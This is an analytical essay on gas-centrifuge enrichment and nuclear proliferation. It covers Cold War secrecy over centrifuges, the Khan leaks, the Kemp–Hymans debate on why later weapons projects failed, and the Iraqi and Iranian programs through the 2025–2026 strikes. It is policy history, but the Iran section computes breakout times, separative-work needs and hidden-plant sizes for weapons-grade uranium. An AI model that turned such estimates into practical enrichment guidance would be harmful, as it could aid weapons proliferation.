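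A centrifuge plant offers few such clues. It draws little power, and most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little uranium leaks out. Instruments cannot detect the traces more than a few kilometers away. In 1961 A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, studied how inspectors might find hidden plants if countries agreed to stop making weapons material. Cameron concluded that "the chances of locating a centrifuge plant are very poor" if its builders intended to hide it.

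Even with regular inspections, a centrifuge plant can allow less warning than a diffusion plant. The IAEA cannot stop a government from making weapons material, so its safeguards are meant to detect the attempt early enough for other governments to respond. A diffusion plant leaves time for this because its thousands of stages take long to settle after a change. A centrifuge stage can be emptied in less than an hour, and a cascade built for reactor fuel can begin producing HEU within days if the operators feed its own product back into it. They can also rearrange the connections between machines, which takes longer but makes the plant more efficient. An AEC official told Congress in 1960 that a cascade of 10,000 centrifuges could switch from fuel to weapons uranium by "changing the plumbing".

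Even a modest civilian plant, one that fuels a single large reactor, would need only about two weeks per significant quantity if it started from natural uranium. If it started from a stock of its own 4% fuel, it could in principle produce one every five days. A converted plant would work less efficiently, but its owner might still have enough for several weapons before diplomats agreed on a response.

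### The attempt to keep it secret

The United States had blocked a sale of centrifuges before anyone in Washington thought they worked well. In 1954, according to declassified records collected by Burr (2015), Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn from Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for the Nazi nuclear program. Brazil also openly asked to buy three small machines from a German company. West Germany was still under Allied occupation law, which restricted enrichment. The American high commissioner there was James Conant, the adviser whom Groves had told ten years earlier that the centrifuge did not merit further expansion.

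The State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the Allied authorities rejected it that November. The department's reasons are not in the records. Three such machines would have taken many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Brazil obtained them a few years later, once West Germany could make its own export decisions. By 1960 an American official described them as slightly obsolete.

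Zippe's work in Virginia made officials take the matter more seriously. In February 1960 the AEC told the CIA, the White House and other departments that a centrifuge plant producing 500 kg of HEU a year, enough for about ten weapons, would be relatively cheap and within reach of 20 countries. Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of country would need to build a small plant, and revised its estimates in 1964 after running its own cascade. The table combines figures from Burr and the National Security Archive.

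| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without American knowledge | 1964 estimate, with some American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help | Not possible | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

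The AEC considered West Germany's program the most advanced in the West, and researchers there were publishing their results. The Dutch were also working openly. If this continued, American secrecy would achieve little, so Secretary of State Christian Herter and AEC chairman John McCone decided to ask both governments to classify the research.

Several officials doubted that this would work. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that secrecy would make people suspect the Germans of military research, and that German companies might see it as an American attempt to protect a monopoly on reactor fuel. Karl Carstens, a senior German diplomat, also worried about suspicions of military research, since West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons. McCone thought controls could hold only "for a while". His longer-term idea was to sell reactor fuel so cheaply that other countries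 would not bother to develop enrichment, though this would have done little to deter a government that wanted a bomb.

When American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960, they found the Germans more willing than they had expected. The British, who had already classified their own program, pointed out that enough information was public for someone to build an inefficient plant. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch program, agreed that German scientists had published a great deal, including on cascades. But they had not released all their practical know-how, which he thought might be the key to restricting the technology. The agreement therefore covered new work but could not make existing knowledge secret.

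The talks on keeping the technology quiet soon leaked to a trade publication, which infuriated the Germans. In October 1960 the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheap route to a bomb. Some of the resulting publicity was exaggerated. Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported that a German centrifuge costing about $1,000 would produce a pound of uranium-235 a year. If that meant weapons-grade uranium, 55 machines could have made a significant quantity annually, but no centrifuge of the period came close to that output.

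That month, West Germany announced its decision to classify the work, and the Netherlands followed in early 1961. The four governments never put their understanding into a treaty, and it became known as the "gentlemen's agreement".

### What secrecy bought

Wellerstein argues that American secrecy mostly restricted Americans, while Europeans could continue more freely. Records that Burr published three years later show that this is too harsh, because the Germans and Dutch introduced their own controls, though these did not stop commercial development either. In 1970 the British, Dutch and West German programs became part of a joint company, Urenco, which made the centrifuge a commercial success. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, recounts that the United States led the world in centrifuge performance for about 25 years but never managed to commercialize its machines.

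Union Carbide's 1964 estimates suggest how much the secrets were worth. Knowledge of American work would save an advanced country three years and an intermediate one about two. For a non-industrial country it was one of several things it could not do without. These were guesses by a contractor, but they fit the different experiences of Steenbeck's group, which took about six years to develop a good machine, and of the Union Carbide team, which started from that machine and had a cascade running in 15 months. (A cascade for research is of course a smaller task than a plant that can supply a bomb.)

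Secrecy probably protected later improvements more than it protected the basic machine. The Virginia reports were already public, and in 1967 an AEC task force conceded that a country might make "significant progress" using unclassified information alone. It still recommended keeping the controls, because the latest American technology could help more countries get a bomb, and sooner. The secret was also easier to guard than most. Through 1966, only about 600 Americans outside the military had been cleared for centrifuge technology, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, which the country was using on an industrial scale.

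The European side was less careful. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for the Dutch branch of Urenco, where he translated German centrifuge plans into Dutch. Security at the Almelo plant was relaxed, and colleagues weren't suspicious when they saw him walking around with a notebook, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. He took the designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. By then, the 1960 agreement had kept the most valuable designs from new weapons programs for about 15 years.

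Secrecy probably accounts for only part of that delay. The countries that tested their first bombs in those years did so without centrifuges. China used uranium from a diffusion plant, and India used plutonium. A government without a centrifuge program may have preferred a method that others had already proved. For governments that did want centrifuges, secrecy probably delayed each program by a few years. That was worthwhile because the controls cost little and gave diplomats time to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

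The delay would have shrunk even without Khan. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the tools needed to make centrifuges were state of the art in the 1950s, but that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. By then a country with competent engineers could develop a basic centrifuge on its own, and keeping the old designs secret could no longer prevent it.

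## National centrifuge programs: did cheaper technology bring more bombs?

The number of nuclear states did not climb quickly once ordinary engineers could build a basic centrifuge. Only three of the countries that began weapons projects from 1970 on have succeeded, and only one of them, Pakistan, made its first weapons with uranium from centrifuges. This suggests that the price of enrichment was not the main thing keeping countries from the bomb.

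Two scholars who studied this record reached conclusions that sound contradictory. Kemp counted the countries that had built centrifuges and concluded that technology is no longer a barrier for a government that wants a bomb. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, found in his count of countries that had tried to build a bomb that they were taking longer and failing more often.

### Kemp's argument

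Kemp's 2014 article reaches its conclusion in roughly these steps:

1. The basic centrifuge is 1960s technology, and nearly every state could build one without foreign help or materials that export controls can cover.
2. The machine has not become any harder to build, while countries' own engineering has kept improving.
3. The history of centrifuge development in twenty countries supports this, as do once-secret American and British government studies.
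4. A hidden centrifuge plant is very hard to detect, so other governments cannot rely on finding one in time.
5. Institutions that work by restricting technology are therefore inadequate, and governments should go back to working on the reasons countries want weapons.

The argument depends mostly on the national histories. The secret studies were largely forecasts, such as the 1960 American estimate that 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant, and they are better evidence of what officials feared than of what happened. Kemp told MIT News that for the histories he had examined 21 programs, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and studied the technical requirements of the centrifuge.

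He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and he thought many or most developing countries could now match those resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several others could have done so. The two figures may measure different things, since a country can have a small team and still get help from abroad.

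Kemp's "minimum" is the handful of engineers and few dozen technicians at his cafeteria-sized plant. He also estimated development times, which Alexander Montgomery reports in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025). Countries that developed their own simple centrifuge took two years on average, while Pakistan took six, working from the more complicated design that Khan had taken from Urenco. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pakistan was attempting a harder machine, but it does suggest that a foreign design can slow a country down.

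Two years is also much less than the five to nine that Union Carbide estimated in the 1960s, partly because Union Carbide's estimate was for building a plant and Kemp's figure is for completing a design. A government that has a working centrifuge still has to make hundreds or thousands more, keep them running together and supply them with uranium gas.

Several countries in the survey that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong engineering industries and never built weapons. Kemp's claim about developing countries is therefore partly an extrapolation. It is reasonable for machine tools, but it is less clear whether the people using them will work together well, which Kemp himself calls the hard part. A state "must know how to run a research and development program", he told MIT News, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions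 had held them back.

Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to a weapon, and further hinder badly run programs. They also force a country to find and fix its own mistakes, which takes time. But he does not expect them to stop a competent government, so he recommends easing the security threats that lead countries to seek weapons and making the bomb a source of shame rather than status, as has largely happened with chemical weapons.

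### Seventeen attempts at a bomb

Experts have long predicted that nuclear weapons would become easy to make. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty producing them. Former CIA director George Tenet later put the price of becoming a nuclear power at $100 million.

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), checked such claims against the record. He started from a list of weapons projects compiled by two other political scientists, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, and kept only the dedicated ones, in which a government had decided to get a bomb. He timed each project from that decision until the first successful test, the deployment of an untested weapon, or the point when the government gave up.

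| Start | Country | Result | Years | Material in the first weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | Success | 3 | Plutonium and HEU |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | Success | 4 | Plutonium |
| 1946 | United Kingdom | Success | 6 | Plutonium |
| 1954 | France | Success | 6 | Plutonium |
| 1955 | China | Success | 9 | HEU |
| 1958 | Israel | Success | 15 | Plutonium |
| 1964 | India | Success | 10 | Plutonium |
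| 1970 | Libya | Abandoned | 33 | |
| 1970 | South Korea | Abandoned | 8 | |
| 1972 | Pakistan | Success | 18 | HEU |
| 1974 | South Africa | Success | 5 | HEU |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | Abandoned | 13 | |
| 1978 | Brazil | Abandoned | 12 | |
| 1980 | North Korea | Success | 29 | Plutonium |
| 1982 | Iraq | Abandoned | 9 | |
| 1985 | Iran | Unresolved | 26 so far | |
| 2001 | Syria | Abandoned | 6 | |

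All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average according to Hymans (7.6 by the figures in the table). Three of the ten that began later succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Iran had no known weapon when the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, although Al-Monitor (2026) reports that by then it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%.

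Chance alone would rarely produce a fall in the success rate this large. Excluding Iran, ten of the 16 finished projects succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the ten successes had been spread at random across the 16 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about once in a hundred times.

The evidence for the slowdown is weaker, because it comes from three countries that have little in common. South Africa needed five years, less than the early average, and North Korea needed 29. Without North Korea, the average for the later successes drops to 11.5 years.

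### Why the later projects did worse

Hymans's explanation is about management. A weapons project needs many scientists and technicians to do meticulous work for years, and he argues that they do it well when their managers respect their professional judgment. In his 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber to explain why some leaders allow this and others do not. In a state with "legal-rational" institutions, rules and habits discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a strongman rules through personal loyalty and can interfere as he likes. The more he wants the bomb, the more he is likely to meddle. Most early projects were in countries with legal-rational institutions, and most later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

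Hymans rejects money as an explanation, because the countries that failed were richer per head, on average, than those that succeeded. He also doubts that experience with nuclear technology makes the difference. Most of the later projects began in countries that already had a research reactor, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had lacked.

China is the obvious difficulty for the theory. Mao's government was poor, isolated and intensely political, yet it tested a bomb after nine years, three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise above political reliability. On its original schedule, the project would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which wrecked China's nuclear submarine program. This explanation is plausible, but explanations of this kind can make a theory hard to refute, because a success in a badly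 governed country can be credited to an exceptional manager instead of counting against the theory. Hymans claims only that neopatrimonial states will usually take longer and fail more often, however, and the table fits that claim.

### Iraq

Iraq spent a decade on enrichment without producing enough uranium for a bomb, even though it had oil money, thousands of technical staff and a leader who wanted one. Historians still disagree about how close it came.

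Iraq bought a research reactor from France in 1976. Israel bombed it in June 1981, convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. David Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraqi scientists had already been looking into enrichment, but the leadership committed itself only after the raid. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the program, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. Albright's account draws on Iraqi documents, interviews and his own part in the inspections.

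In the second half of 1981 the Iraqis compared enrichment methods and judged the centrifuge too difficult. They chose electromagnetic separation, the method used at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, with gaseous diffusion as their second option. They knew electromagnetic separation was expensive and needed a lot of labor, but the Americans had declassified much of the technology, and export controls did not cover the main equipment. The large, stationary electromagnetic machines also suited inexperienced engineers better than fast-spinning rotors did.

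So four decades of progress in enrichment made no difference to Iraq's first choice. Iraq had plenty of money and considered the centrifuge some twenty years after it had supposedly become easy, but rejected it, which counts against Kemp's argument. The case also counts against relying on export controls, because Iraq got around them by choosing a technology so old that nobody was restricting it.

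Progress was slow, and Iraq did not hire a Yugoslav company to build its first production plant, at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, until 1987. Later that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat. Planners wanted each plant to produce 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, a little over half a significant quantity. They expected much more if they could start with slightly enriched uranium, as Y-12's operators had done in 1945. They looked abroad for a supply that inspectors were not watching but apparently never found one.

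The centrifuge program began in August 1987, when the gaseous diffusion group left the main research center for a new site on the edge of Baghdad. Inspectors mostly attributed the split to a feud between the group's leader, Mahdi Ubeidy, and Jaffar, and to the group's belief that the electromagnetic method was not making progress. But Khidhir Hamza, who had worked on the theory of diffusion, said that Ubeidy had boasted he could enrich uranium in the laboratory, failed, and blamed Jaffar.

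Ubeidy's group now answered to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Kamel's organization bought weapons abroad, and its German business contacts led the group to German centrifuge experts. Albright considers the experts' help, from 1988 to 1990, the key to the group's steady progress. The group was aiming for a plant that would make 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. At that rate, producing one significant quantity would take nearly three years.

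When the bombing began in January 1991, Iraq had:

- one electromagnetic plant, at Al Tarmiya, which had been at least a year behind schedule the previous August and whose machines did not work properly
- a second plant at Ash Sharqat, which was not due to receive its machines until the mid-1990s
- a centrifuge program that was still a few years from an operating plant
- a chemical enrichment process that was approaching the pilot stage
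- a crash program, begun in August 1990, to make a single bomb from HEU reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The Iraqis had given themselves six months and were already several months late.

Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war quotes the IAEA's finding that there was no sign Iraq had ever produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. Albright estimates that the enrichment program cost more than $1 billion. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, estimates that the whole nuclear effort, including material production and weapon design, cost $5 to $10 billion and involved 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

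Davis and Kay thought the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) suggested that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources and describes a grossly inefficient program that was nevertheless on the threshold of a weapons capability after ten years. Hymans thinks it was nowhere near that threshold, and quotes Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, who called it "a spectacular failure".

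These estimates differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about Al Tarmiya. Albright estimated that the plant, if it worked, would deliver its first 15 kg in 1992 at the earliest, or in 1993 or later without slightly enriched feed. He thought the faults in its machines made large-scale production unlikely for many years. Iraq had achieved almost nothing in nine years of work, so the case for doubting the plant is stronger. The centrifuges were probably the more serious long-term danger.

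Iraq had at least as much trouble with the electromagnetic method as the Americans had had forty years earlier, even though its engineers could read much of what the Americans had learned. The American plant, Y-12, made its first enriched uranium 14 months after Roosevelt approved the program. In 2012 dollars, the Americans spent $7.6 billion on Y-12 alone, while Iraq spread roughly $2 billion ($1 billion at the time) across five methods. But lack of money hardly explains Iraq's nine years of delay.

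Hymans blames interference from above. According to Mark Hibbs's summary of the argument in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2013), the project was making slow progress until Kamel began taking it over in May 1987. Kamel then created bureaucratic disorder, frightened scientists with impossible deadlines and abruptly switched from the electromagnetic method to centrifuges.

Albright's chronology does not support all of this. The contract for Al Tarmiya and the decision to copy it both date from 1987, and Jaffar became a deputy minister under Kamel rather than losing his job. According to the Iraq Inquiry, British intelligence later concluded that Iraq had made more progress with the electromagnetic method than with the three others it had investigated. Kamel probably did a lot of damage, but the program was already in trouble when he arrived. Work on the electromagnetic method had been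 slow for six years by then, and the centrifuge group made its best progress under him.

Braut-Hegghammer offers a broader explanation based on state capacity. In her comparison, as summarized in the Wilson Center's announcement of a seminar on her book *Unclear Physics*, Iraq almost succeeded and Libya "did not come close". Her explanation is compatible with both Iraq's weak start and Kamel's meddling, but it is harder to test than a claim about Kamel alone.

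### Other reasons for slow progress

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is held by communities of researchers and fades if those communities break up. They suggested that the world could, in principle, gradually "uninvent" the bomb by losing interest in it. They were writing about weapon design, but tacit knowledge matters for centrifuges too. Zippe had enough of it to rebuild his centrifuge from memory. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant on the black market but made almost no progress with it, and inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates.

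Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a secret program, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. That seems right, and it explains why buying equipment saves less time than one might expect. But it does not explain why later projects did worse than early ones, since the Manhattan Project's engineers had nobody to learn enrichment from either.

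In *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Albright argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. This is the most direct challenge to Kemp. If Albright is right, export controls work on the countries they are aimed at, even though a country like Sweden could build a centrifuge unaided.

Kemp could reply that these governments bought foreign technology because it looked like a shortcut, and would have done better building a simple machine themselves. Evidence from North Korea, which started out dependent on foreign suppliers, gives him some support. MIT News reported that Kemp and the security consultant Joshua Pollack searched public sources and found signs that the country may have learned to make centrifuge equipment itself. Montgomery thinks it was probably doing so by 2009.

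Inspections and sanctions may also have contributed to the slowdown, but they cannot explain how it began, because the system was weak until the 1990s. According to an IAEA account of the 1991 inspections in Iraq, there had been years of press speculation about secret work there but no hard information. Inspectors then found large industrial sites, not centrifuge halls in ordinary buildings. After the war, though, inspectors dismantled Iraq's program, and sanctions made it hard to restart. Inspections have probably done more to prevent new projects since then than they did to slow earlier ones.

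Some projects may have failed because the government did not want a bomb very much. Hymans tries to exclude such cases by counting only dedicated projects, and he points out that France succeeded in six years even though its prime ministers wavered for years. But it is hard to separate dedicated projects from half-hearted ones. Montgomery thinks Brazil stopped for lack of a clear motive, and that Libya may have wanted its program partly as a bargaining chip. Hymans moved Yugoslavia onto the list from a lower category because of a 1974 order from President Tito that came to nothing. He also removed Argentina, which would have counted as another failure. Without Brazil, Libya and Yugoslavia, three of the six finished later projects succeeded, still well below the earlier projects' seven out of seven. Weak demand therefore explains some of the failures but probably not all.

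### Where the spread of technology stalls

Montgomery's 2025 essay fits most of these explanations into a sequence of four stages in the spread of a technology, each with its own obstacles. The examples in the last column come from the cases above.

| Stage | What it involves | What can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access to the technology | Export controls, monitoring, sabotage | The secrecy agreement of 1960 |
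| Adoption | They put it into production | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, a weak industrial base | Libya's packing crates |
| Integration | They fit it into a larger program | Poor governance, weak motives, reliance on foreign suppliers | Iraq's rival enrichment groups |
| Stabilization | Other countries try to contain or reverse the spread | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building measures | Libya giving up its program |

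Lower costs help mainly with the first two stages, by putting the technology within reach of more countries and making production easier. They cannot give a government a reason to want the bomb or stop two program directors from feuding. Price is therefore a better predictor of which countries could build a plant than of which will have a weapon.

Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. He argues that countries that bought designs and parts struggled to use them, and that their purchases left a trail for intelligence agencies to follow. This seems too optimistic, because it applies only to countries that buy abroad. A government that built Kemp's simple machine in its own workshops would leave much less of a trail. Montgomery also accepts that centrifuges have no doubt enlarged North Korea's stockpile, even though its first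 test used plutonium, so cheaper enrichment did bring more bombs to a country that already had them.

### Where Kemp and Hymans disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Kemp and Hymans count different things. Kemp counts countries that built a separation machine, whether or not they wanted a weapon. He counts Sweden as a success, while Hymans leaves it out because it never committed itself to a bomb. Hymans counts whole weapons projects, whatever material they used, and few of those provide much evidence about centrifuges. Six of his ten successful countries used plutonium in their first weapons, and the United States used both plutonium and uranium. China enriched its uranium by gaseous diffusion, and South Africa used an aerodynamic process of its own. Centrifuges could have become easy to build while weapons projects, for other reasons, went increasingly badly.

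Kemp and Hymans disagree about how many governments are too badly run to succeed. Kemp expects bad management to hold back "a small subset" of future proliferators, whereas Hymans expects it to hold back most developing countries that try. Hymans is probably closer to the truth, because the governments that want weapons seem more likely than others to be badly run. Montgomery cites research finding that non-military personalist regimes seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often.

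Kemp's best reply would be that Hymans's record comes from an era of very large projects. A dictator can demoralize 7,000 scientists and set their departments against one another, but a few dozen people in one building are easier to manage and to leave alone. Hymans considers whether small teams that buy what they need abroad might do better in future, and answers that bad managers make poor use of foreign help. His answer doesn't cover a small team that makes its own machines. North Korea may be the nearest example, but outsiders know very little about how it ran its centrifuge program.

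Neither Kemp nor Hymans would rely mainly on restricting technology. Kemp thinks a competent government can get around the restrictions. Hymans thinks a government's incompetence often gives diplomats more time than they realize. He also thinks openness can help, because many of the Yugoslav scientists who trained in Western laboratories stayed abroad or turned against the bomb.

Kemp and Hymans would give different advice about a suspicious program, however. Kemp's findings suggest that a small plant could be finished before anyone noticed it. Hymans worries more that exaggerated fears lead to unnecessary wars, as in Iraq in 2003. His averages are a good reason to doubt claims that a bomb is only months away, but they are a weak basis for waiting, because South Africa's project, one of the three later ones that succeeded, took only five years.

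## Iran: an enrichment program under inspection, sanctions and bombing

By Hymans's count, Iran's nuclear project had lasted 41 years in 2026, longer than any finished project in his table, and Iran still had no known weapon. Yet by 2025 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one within days. Its centrifuges descended from designs Abdul Qadeer Khan took from Urenco, so Iran is a long-running test of what a government can do with cheap enrichment technology when other governments try to stop it.

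### From purchased parts to 60% uranium

Iran's nuclear program began under the Shah. According to Zimmt's *The Second Imposed War*, published by an Israeli research institute, Ayatollah Khomeini froze the program after the 1979 revolution, and the government revived it in the mid-1980s, when Iraq was attacking Iran with missiles and chemical weapons. In 1987 Iran obtained centrifuge drawings and sample parts from Khan's network. In the mid-1990s it bought parts for about 500 more centrifuges and complained to the suppliers about their quality. Iranian engineers first tested centrifuges with uranium gas in 1999. In April 2006 they enriched uranium to 3.5% in a cascade of 164 centrifuges.

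Iran took 19 years to get from its first centrifuge parts to a working cascade, about three times as long as Kemp's figure for Pakistan. A little of the delay was political, because Iran suspended enrichment work for most of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The rest fits both Kemp's suggestion that a complicated foreign design can slow a country down and Albright's view that Iran could not have made centrifuges by itself, since nobody knows how long an Iranian design would have taken.

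Once one cascade worked, Iran added others much faster. By the end of 2007 it had about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site. By 2013 it had about 19,000 there and at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, and roughly half of them were running. Nearly all were IR-1s, Iran's version of Khan's machine, which does about 0.9 SWU a year. The expansion continued despite United Nations sanctions, imposed in 2006, and a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel and which apparently wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2010.

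In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States and five other powers. The agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, using at most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Iran exported 97% of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections that went well beyond the IAEA's usual ones (Bunn 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*).

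President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the next year. In January 2021 it started enriching to 20%, and in February it ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. In April it began enriching to 60%, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the 60% stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. This agrees with the earlier calculation that one significant quantity requires 42 kg of 60% uranium.

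### Why breakout time fell

American officials estimated that the 2015 agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. By mid-2025, Iran needed days to produce enough material for a first bomb and weeks for ten, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Iran had better machines and more enriched uranium by then, and the separative-work formula can be used to estimate roughly how much each contributed to the shorter time.

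Under the 2015 limits, 5,060 IR-1s could do about 4,500 SWU a year. The permitted stock was enough for only 7.6 kg of the 28 kg of 90% uranium in one significant quantity, and Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. Producing all 28 kg this way would have taken about 4,460 SWU, almost exactly a year's work, which matches the official estimate.

Zimmt puts the number of centrifuges operating at Natanz in 2025 at roughly 15,000. Many were newer models with several times the output of an IR-1. If we assume an average of 3 SWU a year per centrifuge, Natanz could do 45,000 SWU a year, ten times the capacity allowed in 2015. Iran would have achieved that increase by running three times as many machines, with about three times the average output per machine.

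The stock of enriched uranium made a larger difference. Most of the separative work comes early in enrichment, so going from 60% to 90% takes only about 120 SWU per significant quantity. The table gives the time needed to produce one significant quantity with each combination of machines and starting material, again assuming waste containing 0.3% uranium-235.

| | Stock allowed in 2015 | 60% uranium held in 2025 |
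|---|---|---|
| Machines allowed in 2015 | 12 months | 10 days |
| Machines of 2025 (assumed capacity) | 5 weeks | 1 day |

Better and more numerous machines alone would have cut the time from a year to five weeks. Without any new centrifuges, the stock of 60% uranium would have cut it to ten days. All four figures are minimums, because converting the cascades would add time. For the entire 60% stock, the formula gives ten or eleven days with the 2025 machines, and Zimmt estimates less than two weeks.

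This division of credit understates the centrifuges' role, because they also produced the stock. Enriching 440.9 kg of uranium to 60% takes about 55,000 SWU, which would have taken the plant allowed in 2015 12 years. The centrifuges Iran had in 2025 could have done it in about 15 months. The newer centrifuges therefore mattered mainly because they let Iran do most of the enrichment needed for ten bombs in a few years, openly and under inspection, before anyone had decided to build one.

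Breakout estimates cover only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The Arms Control Association expected Iran to need several more months to build a crude device, and a year or more to build a warhead that a missile could carry.

### The strikes and the war

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. American intelligence agencies had concluded in March that Iran was not building one, and the Arms Control Association, which condemned the attack, notes that no government had presented evidence that Iran had decided to build one.

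Israel had no conventional weapon able to destroy Fordow. On June 21 the United States dropped 12 of its largest conventional bombs there. It also bombed Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, apparently to block the entrances to tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium. The fighting lasted 12 days.

A much longer war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They hit Natanz once more on March 21, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). The United States and Iran announced a two-week ceasefire on April 7 and later extended it indefinitely, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026).

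On June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes its nuclear terms. Iran repeated its commitment never to develop nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to end its sanctions. They left whether Iran could continue enriching to a final agreement, to be negotiated within 60 days. They also agreed to settle the future of the enriched stock, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. That was a sensible minimum, because the stock had shortened breakout time more than the centrifuges had.

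Nine days after the signing, American forces struck Iran again in response to an alleged drone attack on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. On July 8 Trump declared the ceasefire "over". Iran announced on July 18 that it had stopped carrying out its side of the memorandum, and the 60 days ended on August 17 without an agreement. Days later the United States imposed new sanctions.

### What the bombing destroyed

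The table describes the program after the June 2025 strikes and draws on the Arms Control Association, Zimmt and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

| Part of the program | Before the strikes | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, underground plant | 102 cascades, 83 running | Probably inoperable, with about 15,000 centrifuges lost |
| Natanz, pilot plant | Made small amounts of 60% uranium | Destroyed |
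| Fordow | 16 cascades, made most of the 60% uranium | Badly damaged, but the extent is uncertain |
| Isfahan, conversion plants | Made uranium gas, with an unused line for uranium metal | Badly damaged |
| Isfahan, enrichment plant | Declared on June 12, 2025, never inspected | Unknown |
| 60% uranium | 440.9 kg | Unverified, much of it probably in tunnels at Isfahan |
| Spare centrifuges | Unmonitored since February 2021 | Probably at least several hundred left |

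American officials disagreed about how far this set Iran back. An early Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated a delay of months, and a later intelligence assessment estimated one to two years. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said Iran would need years to rebuild the three main sites. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A plant the size of Natanz could well take years to replace, but Iran would not need one that large to finish enriching uranium that was already at 60%.

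Zimmt thinks 100 to 200 advanced centrifuges working for several weeks at a hidden site might be enough for that. The Arms Control Association's worst case, in which Iran had already equipped such a site and moved uranium to it, would also take weeks. There is no public evidence that this has happened. In late October 2025 Grossi reported that Iran was not enriching uranium. A senior Israeli official expected Israel to detect any attempt to dig out the buried stock and to respond with another attack.

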